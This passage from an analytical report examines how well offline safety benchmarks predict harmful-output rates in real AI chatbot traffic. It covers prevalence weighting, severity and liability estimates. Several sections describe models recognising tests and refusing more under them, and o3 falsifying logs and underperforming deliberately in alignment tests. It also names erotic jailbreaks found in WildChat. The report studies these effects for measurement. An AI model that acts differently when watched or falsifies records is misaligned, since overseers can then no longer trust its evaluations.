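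The traffic measurement may also understate the improvement. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the rare unsafe conversations. If the number of false positives stays steady, the measured fall is smaller than the real one. For example, if an update cut real failures from 100 to 10 while false positives stayed at 38, the total count would drop from 138 to 48, a fall of 65% rather than 90%.

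The close match for self-harm depends on which test and which edition of the scores is used. The addendum tests self-harm separately on users who express intent and on requests for instructions, and from the August model to the October one, failures fell by 47% on the first test and 44% on the second. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two models. They now tied at 0.893 on intent, while failures on instructions fell by 60%. The offline improvement in self-harm therefore ranges from nothing to about 60%. The August model's emotional-reliance score also rose in the new scores, from 0.507 to 0.688, but failures still fell by about 95%.

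Clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated graders did. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The results cannot confirm the declines in the table because the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so even expert labels are quite uncertain.

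### What else could have moved the traffic figures

OpenAI does not describe a control group for the October figures, so they appear to be before-and-after comparisons, and ChatGPT changed in other ways between August 15 and late October. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28 that OpenAI had started testing this routing, which could switch models mid-chat. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

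For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model." The offline tests covered only the model, so the similarity between 61% and 65% could be partly a coincidence.

Routing could have raised or lowered the figures. On the November mental-health scores, GPT-5 Thinking got 0.466, while GPT-5 Instant got 0.251 in its August version and 0.944 in its October version. Sending a difficult conversation to GPT-5 Thinking would probably have helped before the update and hurt after it. OpenAI also routed some conversations to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive topics, and it does not say how many went to each model.

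Measured rates can also change with the detection method because these conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%. It warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly and that its estimates may shift as its methods and users change.

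### Small changes in A/B tests

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, allows a better-controlled comparison. OpenAI published offline scores and A/B test results in the same three areas for both the Instant and Thinking models. The changes were small, and OpenAI was not trying to repair a known fault in each area.

| Model and behaviour | Offline score, old model to new (higher is better) | A/B reading for the new model |
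|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 to 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 to 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Instant, self-harm | Intent 0.893 to 0.909; instructions 0.943 to 0.950 | No change, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 to 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 to 0.785 | Better, high confidence |
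| Thinking, self-harm | Intent 0.959 to 0.958; instructions 0.979 to 0.950 | Better, low confidence |

The two measures moved in the same direction in only two of the six rows. The only A/B result with high statistical confidence, on emotional reliance in GPT-5.1 Thinking, contradicts the offline score. This suggests that a change of a few points on the offline tests is a poor guide to what users will experience. The benchmark also predicted small changes poorly across the GPT-5 upgrades. Several of the offline differences are small enough to be noise, so these results are not strong evidence that the tests predict the wrong direction.

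OpenAI points out that the offline conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models, and that the A/B test measurements have wide error bars.

Offline and online results showed the same kind of disagreement for two later releases. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the self-harm score fell from 0.923 to 0.895, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on users. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the emotional-reliance score in conversations with simulated users fell from 0.995 to 0.963, a drop that was not statistically significant, and OpenAI again saw no increase online. In both cards, OpenAI promises to investigate these "disparities".

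The drop in GPT-5.3 Instant's score means that failures rose by about 36%, an increase that a small trial would probably have missed. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group in an A/B test would need enough replies for the old model to produce about 140 failures. At 5 failures per 100,000 replies, roughly the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for self-harm in the Thinking models, that is almost three million replies per group. OpenAI does not give the size of its trials, so "no increase" could mean that the benchmark wrongly indicated an increase or that the trial was too small to detect a real one.

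### Measurements from other developers

All these paired figures come from OpenAI. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI has published anything similar. Anthropic has published a sycophancy rate from real traffic and an offline sycophancy comparison, but they cover different Claude models.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 38,000 were requests for personal guidance, and an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationship advice and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic then used the patterns it found to write synthetic relationship conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

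Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice and improved in other areas too. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things change between models.

This test has the same selection problem as OpenAI's hard prompts, and a further difficulty is that the new model receives the older model's bad replies as if they were its own. Anthropic used the same method for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and cautions that the results do not measure how well Claude responds from the start of a conversation.

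The comparison still needs a sycophancy rate from Opus 4.7's own users. If the improvement carried over fully to real use and the earlier sample was typical of Opus 4.6, the rate in relationship advice would fall from 25% to about 12%. A sample as large as the first would contain about 4,500 conversations about relationships. Sycophancy is common enough that Anthropic could detect a change of that size with far fewer.

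## Benchmark prompts that models can recognise as tests

OpenAI's sycophancy and mental-health tests used real or realistic conversations, but researchers wrote most of the prompts in public harmful-prompt benchmarks. The form of those prompts can make a model look safer than it is with users. A prompt may contain triggering cues, meaning blunt wording that makes refusal easy. It may also look so much like a test that the model answers more cautiously than it would answer a user. Triggering cues can raise a safety score even when the model does not recognise the test, so the evidence for each effect is separate.

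### The wording of AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets that supplied prompts for many later benchmarks. They pooled the sets, removed common words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "give", and displayed the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and three-word phrases. Openly criminal or dangerous wording, such as "steal" and "without getting caught", was unusually prominent. They argue that even unskilled people with harmful aims rarely write this way, because such language sets off safety filters.

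They also found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-copy at a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for its mathematics sample.

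Repeated prompts make a benchmark less informative than its size suggests, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. At a threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Kaur's factor of about 14, for zero failures on AdvBench when the full rate is 1%, is based on all 520 prompts being independent. With 207 independent prompts, the factor is about 3.

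All ten models that Golchin and Wetter tested answered most of the original requests safely, but they gave harmful answers to most of the requests when the cues were absent.

### Evidence about real misuse

Golchin and Wetter did not compare the benchmarks with a sample of harmful requests from real users. They define real attacks as prompts that hide their purpose, are carefully designed and differ from everyday prompts, and they support this definition with earlier work on computer security, social engineering and red-teaming. That work mostly concerns people trying to get past a defence. But many harmful requests to a chatbot come from people who are curious, angry or in distress and have no reason to disguise what they want.

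The duplication test also doesn't measure the third property, which is how far an attack differs from ordinary use. It only compares benchmark prompts with one another. Real misuse can be repetitive too. In WildChat, a small group of users sent the same few jailbreaks thousands of times.

WildChat gives some support to both sides. Its jailbreaks show that some users design their requests to get past safeguards. But OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 6% of user turns, and a classifier of harmful text probably finds blunt requests more easily than disguised ones, so a fair number of real users are blunt. The share of harmful requests that contain cues is still unmeasured, but anyone could estimate it by running the same word count on the harmful part of a public chat log.

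Removing the cues from a prompt may also change the request. GPT-5.1 both prepared the changed prompts and judged whether the replies served the original purpose, so a misunderstood request could affect both steps. Its instructions were to rate a reply as safer if the changed prompt had lost the original purpose, and Golchin and Wetter compared its ratings with human ratings. These precautions are useful, but they test the ratings of replies and only indirectly test whether the original and changed prompts make the same request.

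The paper shows that models' refusals depend heavily on wording, but it is much weaker evidence of how often models fail with real users. Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the effect on requests that people actually sent. Their three small Instruct models failed far more often on harmful WildChat prompts than on StrongREJECT, though they still answered most of the WildChat prompts safely. The two sets cover different topics, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

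Golchin and Wetter suggest that developers' internal tests probably rely on similar cues, since the models also appear reasonably safe in those tests. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are an exception because they are real user conversations. They still predicted the direction of change only slightly better than chance, so real wording alone does not make a benchmark predictive.

### Updated prompts and the order of models

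If cues made every model look safer by the same amount, a benchmark would understate harm but still rank the models correctly. *AIR-BENCH Live*, published in July 2026, partly tests this. Naphade ran 14 models on the original English prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024 and on the updated ones, with GPT-5.4-mini grading both. On average, models scored 0.06 points lower on the updated prompts, on a scale where 1 means the model refused everything.

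Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the maximum of 1.00 on both sets because of their providers' filters. The table ranks the other twelve against each other.

| Model | 2024 prompts | Updated prompts | Change | Place, 2024 to updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 1 to 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 2 to 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 3 to 2 |
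| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 4 to 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 5 to 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 6 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 7 to 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 8 to 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 | 9 to 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 10 to 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 11 to 9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 12 to 12 |

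The uneven drops changed the ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.11 points safer than GPT-4o on the 2024 prompts but 0.07 points less safe on the updated ones. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.69, and 15 of the 66 pairs of models switch order. Much of the agreement comes from Haiku and Mistral Large, which score far from the rest on both sets. Among the ten models between them, the correlation is only 0.45.

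Some of this reshuffling is noise. Six models score between 0.61 and 0.67 on the updated prompts, and with 670 prompts per model, differences of one or two hundredths mean little. Kimi K2's drop of 0.19 is far too large to be noise. A customer who had chosen Kimi K2 over Llama 3.3 70B because of its 0.20-point lead would find the two about equal on the updated prompts.

The old scores didn't indicate which models would do badly on new wording. Naphade says that the largest drops came among the more compliant models, which is true of the updated scores. In the 2024 test, though, Kimi K2 had looked like one of the safest models and DeepSeek V3.2 had been in the middle. GPT-4o was one of the most compliant on the old prompts, but its score barely changed.

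The comparison does not isolate the effect of triggering cues. The updated prompts still state their risky purpose plainly, because Naphade instructed the model that wrote them to make it clear. Half of them also carry a preamble that appeals to authority, and some cover 21 kinds of risk that the 2024 set lacks. GPT-5.4-mini both wrote the updated English prompts and graded the models' replies to them. The result shows that a model's rank can depend on the benchmark edition, but without harmful-output rates from production, it can't show which edition is closer to real use.

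### How easily a model can detect a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 using its responses in real traffic, replays of its own traffic and six groups of tests. A separate call to GPT-5.2 read each full conversation and classified it as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each test group as tests, compared with 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of replayed traffic.

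The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. If a model made the same judgements as the detector and became more cautious whenever it identified a test, it would also be more cautious in about one real conversation in 19.

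None of the six groups contains ordinary harmful requests. Two test for scheming (covertly pursuing goals against the developer's wishes) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The other four test mathematics, coding and research skills. Williams and colleagues did not run the detector on Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations and probably have fewer of these telltale features. A blunt request from AdvBench may also be hard to distinguish from a real user's rude message. The near-perfect detection rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for harmful-prompt benchmarks.

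The detector also had an advantage because the researchers asked it directly whether the conversation was a test. Models seldom raise the matter themselves. A second grader checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found such statements in 26.8% of responses to the scheming tests, 1.2% of responses to the reward-hacking tests and none of the responses to the capability tests. The rate was 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in the replays.

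Open models' responses to harmful-prompt benchmarks sometimes mention that the prompt may be a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) sampled 100 HarmBench prompts and found test awareness in 22.9% of responses from QwQ-32B, 13.0% from a Qwen3 model and 7.1% from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Noticing a test without behaving differently

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows o3 through part of its training, before OpenAI trained it for safety. Over that period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of these tests, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Its rate of misaligned actions on this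 test fluctuated during the training but showed no significant net change.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a response. In two other tests, metagaming and misaligned actions rose or fell together between a late training checkpoint and the released o3. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. If noticing the grader simply made the model behave better, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions. But safety training changed many things between the checkpoint and the release, so these figures don't isolate the effect of awareness.

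*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes evidence that test awareness affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed some internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model stated test awareness less often and misbehaved more. This result and OpenAI's are both about misaligned actions, and test awareness could affect refusals of harmful requests differently.

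### Telling models that they are being tested

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on refusal. It tested four open-weight models on 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English and five Indian languages. A short note preceded each request, and in the baseline condition it said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The table gives the average change in refusal rate from that baseline, in percentage points.

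| What the added note told the model | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same, written as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit note raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly in 23. In English, refusal rose by 10.6 points for harmful requests but only 1.1 points for benign ones.

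A shift of this size matters most for models that already refuse nearly all harmful requests. If a model answered 20% of harmful English requests from users and the note lowered that by 10.6 points, its benchmark failure rate would be about 9%, less than half its rate on user requests.

Garg and colleagues measured the effect of telling models they are being tested, which normal benchmark prompts don't do. Recognising a test from its wording alone could have a much smaller effect. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the two models that had one, so the results may not hold for the largest reasoning models. Garg and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that test awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour when models state it unprompted.

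### Awareness that arises unprompted

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied test awareness that Qwen3-32B developed on its own. They sampled 500 responses to each of the 55 prompts that had produced the most test awareness in FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests related to national security and public safety.

The model refused 34.7% of the time when it stated no awareness of being tested, 42.6% when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it reasoned that the user was testing its safety. A model that takes a harmful request for a test of its abilities may be almost as willing to answer as one that does not suspect a test.

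The refusal rate over all responses was 44.7%. If responses without stated awareness of testing show how the model would treat users, awareness raised its measured refusal rate by ten points. That increase is probably larger than on most benchmarks, since Zhuang and Aranguri selected prompts that produced awareness. The evidence is also correlational. Some of the 55 prompts produced much more awareness than others, and a more blatant request could make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse.

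To test for cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about being tested into model reasoning that had not mentioned testing, then let the model continue. Sentences about testing its abilities led to less refusal than sentences about testing its safety. In the main comparison, refusal was 21.9 points lower after a sentence about following complex instructions than after one about the ability to refuse. This is good evidence that the kind of test mentioned in a model's reasoning affects its answer. Zhuang and Aranguri caution that the experiment does not compare either condition with behaviour among real users.

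### Separating awareness from refusal inside a model

Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, then see whether refusal falls. But the same alteration may weaken refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined this problem in QwQ-32B. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, and held those neurons at their ordinary level.

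The intervention nearly eliminated the model's statements that it was being tested, and its refusal rate fell as well. But it fell even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. On a fixed set of such questions from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, altering 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while altering 30,000 randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

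Feng and colleagues then divided the fall in refusal among three possible causes:

- The missing sentences about tests accounted for 4% to 10% of the fall, and the data are also consistent with no contribution at all.
- A direct effect on the internal signal for refusal accounted for 48% to 57%.
- Awareness that the model never put into words, together with any other internal changes, accounted for the remaining 39% to 47%.

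By this estimate, awareness of any kind explains at most about half of the fall. Experiments that suppress awareness and attribute the whole change in behaviour to it therefore overstate its effect, and this may apply to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result. When Feng and colleagues altered only 1,000 neurons, stated awareness dropped significantly, but refusal on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, stayed near its original level. They did the full analysis on one model, and their estimate depends on how well they identified the refusal signal.

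### Awareness and the direction of change

Changes in test awareness between model versions could mislead a developer even if awareness has only a modest effect on refusal. Feng and colleagues compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. On SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, the model stated test awareness at similar rates after the first two stages but substantially more often after the third, which used reinforcement learning. An Alignment Forum post by Bharadwaj summarises similar findings from the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. Newer open-weight models stated test awareness more often, and this inflated their measured safety.

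Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises them as tests and 70% when it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of benchmark prompts as tests, its benchmark failure rate is 27.5%. If its successor has the same two refusal rates but recognises 40% of the prompts as tests, its benchmark failure rate is 20%. The developer would report 27% fewer failures, but the failure rate on harmful user requests that neither model mistakes for tests would still be 30%.

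## Weighting benchmark failures by how often each request occurs

Even a model that treats test prompts exactly as it treats users can have a misleading benchmark score, because benchmarks and users ask for different mixes of harmful things. Yu and colleagues propose a correction that needs only public data. For each category of harm, they multiply the share of benchmark prompts that a model does not refuse by the category's prevalence in real use:

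estimated harmful-output rate = (1 − refusal rate on the benchmark) × (share of user queries in the category)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the test prompts in each of two categories, which make up 1% and 0.1% of traffic. Multiplying the 10% failure rate by each category's share of traffic gives an estimated 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns in the first category and 10 in the second, even though the benchmark scores are identical.

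Yu and colleagues apply the formula to 20 models in four categories. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), whose 5,694 prompts cover 314 kinds of risk named in government regulations and company policies. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, where Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 5.93% of turns as sexual, 0.79% as violent, 0.14% as hateful and 0.05% as concerning self-harm. The models refuse sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but their estimated output of sexual content is about ten times as high, mostly because sexual turns are 7.5 times as common as violent ones in the WildChat figures.

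### When the weights change the order of models

Within a category, every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same weight, so weighting cannot change the models' order. It can change the order of their totals if they are weak in different categories, and they often are. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese safety questions, found that the order of models changed from one risk category to another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants on audio input. On physical harm, Gemini-3-flash's unsafe-response rate was 28.2 points below its average, and on psychological harm it was 17.2 points above. A change in the mix of requests could therefore move its overall rate by as much as 45 points without any change in the model.

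Two of the fourteen models in *AIR-BENCH Live*, here called P and Q, illustrate the weighting. The estimates use 1 minus each model's score as its failure rate.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score on depicting violence | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Score on adult content | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Estimate with WildChat weights, per 100,000 turns | 2,451 | 2,174 |
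| Estimate with ShareGPT weights, per 100,000 turns | 53 | 61 |

P has the better average, but Q looks safer with WildChat's weights because it does better on sexual content, which WildChat users request far more often than violent content. Q looks safer only if sexual requests are more than about three times as common as violent ones. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, the Moderation API flagged 0.08% of turns as sexual and 0.06% as violent, so P looks safer with ShareGPT's weights.

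Yu and colleagues write that their weighting preserves the models' ranking. This must be true within each category, but when the four categories are added together, Llama 3 8B moves ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

The choice of chat log therefore matters a great deal, more than the choice of classifier. Zhao and colleagues also ran the Detoxify classifier on WildChat, and it flagged 4.81% of turns as sexually explicit, close to the Moderation API's 5.93%. The Moderation API's figure for WildChat is about 70 times as high as its figure for ShareGPT. Neither log shows what people ask of a particular company's product, so a developer should use weights from its own traffic if it can.

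### A rough test on ChatGPT

Yu and colleagues had no production rates for their 20 models, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 allow a rough test of the method. For the five categories that appear in both sources, the table shows GPT-5.4's failure rate on Challenging Prompts multiplied by each category's prevalence in WildChat, alongside the production rate that Williams and colleagues measured.

| Category | Benchmark failures | WildChat prevalence | Estimate per 100,000 | Production rate per 100,000 | Error |
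|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 5.93% | 397 | 110.2 | 3.6× |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.70% | 147 | 63.4 | 2.3× |
| Violence (graphic gore) | 16.9% | 0.79% | 134 | 13.7 | 9.7× |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.14% | 8.0 | 39.0 | 4.9× |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.05% | 0.65 | 3.7 | 5.7× |

Weighting helps show which harms are most common. Across categories, the rank correlation with production rates is 0.5 for benchmark failure rates and 0.9 for the weighted estimates, which put only gore and hate in the wrong order.

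The estimated rates are off by a median factor of 4.9. Three are too high, probably because Challenging Prompts are harder than most harmful requests. The other two are too low, which is more puzzling because harder prompts should push the estimates up. If 0.14% of ChatGPT turns were hateful requests, GPT-5.4 would have had to answer 28% of them harmfully to reach its production rate, yet it failed on only 5.7% of the hateful requests in Challenging Prompts. Either ChatGPT users make such requests more often than WildChat users did, or many hateful replies follow requests that the Moderation API would not flag. The API's categories also differ from OpenAI's policies for ChatGPT, which could explain part of the gap.

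The same calculation can rank GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by their totals over the five categories, ignoring any overlap between categories. The rank correlation with the production totals is −0.6 for the unweighted average failure rate and 0 for the weighted estimate. Four models are too few for this improvement to be strong evidence that weighting helps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also have nearly the same production total (178.2 and 178.9 per 100,000), and swapping their ranks would raise both correlations by 0.6.

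The weighted total ranks GPT-5.2 as the safest of the four models, although its production total was the second highest. More than half of each model's weighted total comes from sexual content, where GPT-5.2 had the fewest benchmark failures but a higher production rate than GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. Weighting by prevalence makes the total depend mainly on how well the benchmark measures the most common harm, and sexual content was one of the harms it predicted worst for OpenAI's models.

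### Differences within a category

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in that category. If this is wrong, changing the category weights can't fix it. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on Challenging Prompts but better in ChatGPT, and any positive weight still makes GPT-5.1 look worse in that category. For the same reason, the benchmark gets the direction of change right in 16 of 27 cases with or without weighting.

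Yu and colleagues themselves cite evidence against this assumption. Ghosh and colleagues grouped prompts by how models responded to them and found that the label "violent wrongdoing" covered separate clusters, such as operational planning and role-play in a story. A model could refuse nearly all requests to plan an attack and still write violent scenes. Its failure rate for the category would then depend on how many prompts of each type the benchmark contains. They also found that some harmless prompts drew harmful responses and clustered with unsafe prompts. Category weights based on flagged requests would miss those harmless prompts.

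The benchmark prompts and the WildChat requests also differ in form. Language models wrote most of the *AIR-Bench 2024* prompts, which people then reviewed, and each is a single message. Many sexual requests in WildChat include elaborate instructions to ignore the rules. Three jailbreaks for erotic writing (Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan) appear 6,470 times, and Zhao and colleagues found that they succeeded between 62% and 68% of the time against the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the period. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how it would handle these.

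Splitting categories more finely would reduce the problem, for example by weighting operational and fictional requests separately. But anyone with a chat log for estimating weights can instead run the logged requests through the model, as Williams and colleagues did with WildChat. This avoids having to assume that test prompts resemble real ones. Even self-harm, at 0.05% of about 2.6 million turns, would supply some 1,300 flagged turns. Weighting is still useful when someone has a model's published scores but no access to the model, or when a kind of request is too rare for the log to contain enough examples.

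### From a failure rate to an expected cost

Yu and colleagues convert a failure rate into money. In their example, they calculate a chatbot's annual liability for copyright violations by multiplying five factors, each of which needs its own data.

| Factor | Estimate | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copyright jailbreak requests that the model answers | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's results on HarmBench |
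| Share of queries that are such requests | about 1% | Counts of common jailbreaks in WildChat |
| Chance that a violation leads to legal action | about 0.2% | 3,944 US copyright suits a year, divided by about 2 million takedown notices |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | A platform with 1,000 daily users who each send 10 queries |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | US court awards of statutory damages |

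The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They present it as an illustration of the method and encourage others to substitute their own figures. In this example, a failure rate well below 1% can still produce a noticeable cost. With these figures, the platform would face legal action less than once every two years, so in most years the cost would be zero.

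The second factor is the weakest. It counts all uses of seven common jailbreaks, whatever the purpose, and the three erotic ones account for about two-thirds of the total. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates copyright requests made through jailbreaks but leaves out people who ask for a protected text without one. They also divide the number of uses by the number of conversations in WildChat, while the fourth factor counts individual queries. Dividing by turns instead would reduce the share from about 1% to 0.4%.

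A more important problem is that the loss per case, $31,591, is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can make much higher. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the typical one at $2.9 million. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected liability rises from $14,000 to roughly $180,000 a year. Yu and colleagues estimate that high-severity assumptions would raise the liability by a factor of 100 or more, but they treat this as a separate scenario, when part of the increase belongs in the expected value.

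### Refusal is not the same as harmlessness

The weighting formula counts every response that is not a refusal as harmful. *AIR-Bench 2024* uses the same three scores as *AIR-BENCH Live*, but its refusal rate counts only full refusals, so a vague or partial answer adds as much to the weighted estimate as full compliance.

The error grows as developers train models to refuse less. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to give safe answers to some requests that an older model might have refused. A reasoning model graded the unsafe responses on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combined the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. The new training reduced the share of unsafe responses and the severity of those that remained. An estimate based on refusals could rise after this training even though the model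 had become less harmful.

### Rare but severe harms

Adding up harmful outputs gives an erotic story the same weight as instructions for suicide. At the request rates in WildChat, a model that answered every self-harm request harmfully would produce 50 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, while one that answered 1% of sexual requests harmfully would produce 59, so the first model would rank as safer by this measure.

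Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to multiply likelihood by severity, as safety engineers do. But sexual and self-harm requests differ so much in frequency that a self-harm reply would have to count about 120 times as much as a sexual one for the two categories to have equal influence at equal failure rates. The nonzero severity weights in their own example benchmark, which covers mental-health conversations with American teenagers, range only from 0.1 to 1.

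That benchmark's combined score can also hide how models compare per conversation. Yu and colleagues estimate the monthly conversations on each platform by multiplying the number of teenagers who use AI for mental-health advice, how often they use it, the platform's share of users and the prevalence of each problem. They then multiply this by the severity of each scenario and by how far the model's replies fall short of a good response. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden of harm is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the "good" threshold in 12.5% of cases. The difference is so large because the calculation uses a 59% share of users for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's burden is about 30% lower than Claude Sonnet 5's.

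The total helps a public-health agency see where most of the poor replies occur, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots. The prevalence figures are also a proxy, because they come from a survey of how many teenagers have each problem, not of what they ask chatbots. Yu and colleagues call the results illustrations of possible exposure, not counts of actual harm.

The most severe harms barely affect a total weighted by frequency. Suppose one turn in 10 million is a serious request for help with a biological weapon. A model that answered all of them would add 0.01 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-5.4's production rate for sexual content. A severity weight would have to exceed 11,000 for these failures to count as much as the sexual content, and the choice of weight would then largely decide the result. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu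 and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds. Safety engineers also set target probabilities for dangerous failures, which avoids trading one harm off against another. A developer who set a separate limit for weapons assistance could not offset a failure there by refusing more erotica.

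## Harm classifiers tested on benchmarks and on real chat logs

The prevalence figures in those estimates came from a classifier, OpenAI's Moderation API, and classifiers make mistakes. When a classifier filters a product's traffic, any harmful content it misses reaches users. If it is instead used to measure how often replies are harmful, its misses lower the measured rate and its false alarms raise it. In both roles, a good benchmark score is useful only if the classifier performs similarly well on real conversations.

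Most studies score guards by F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags) with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Papers usually multiply it by 100, so a perfect guard scores 100.

### Early classifiers and real prompts

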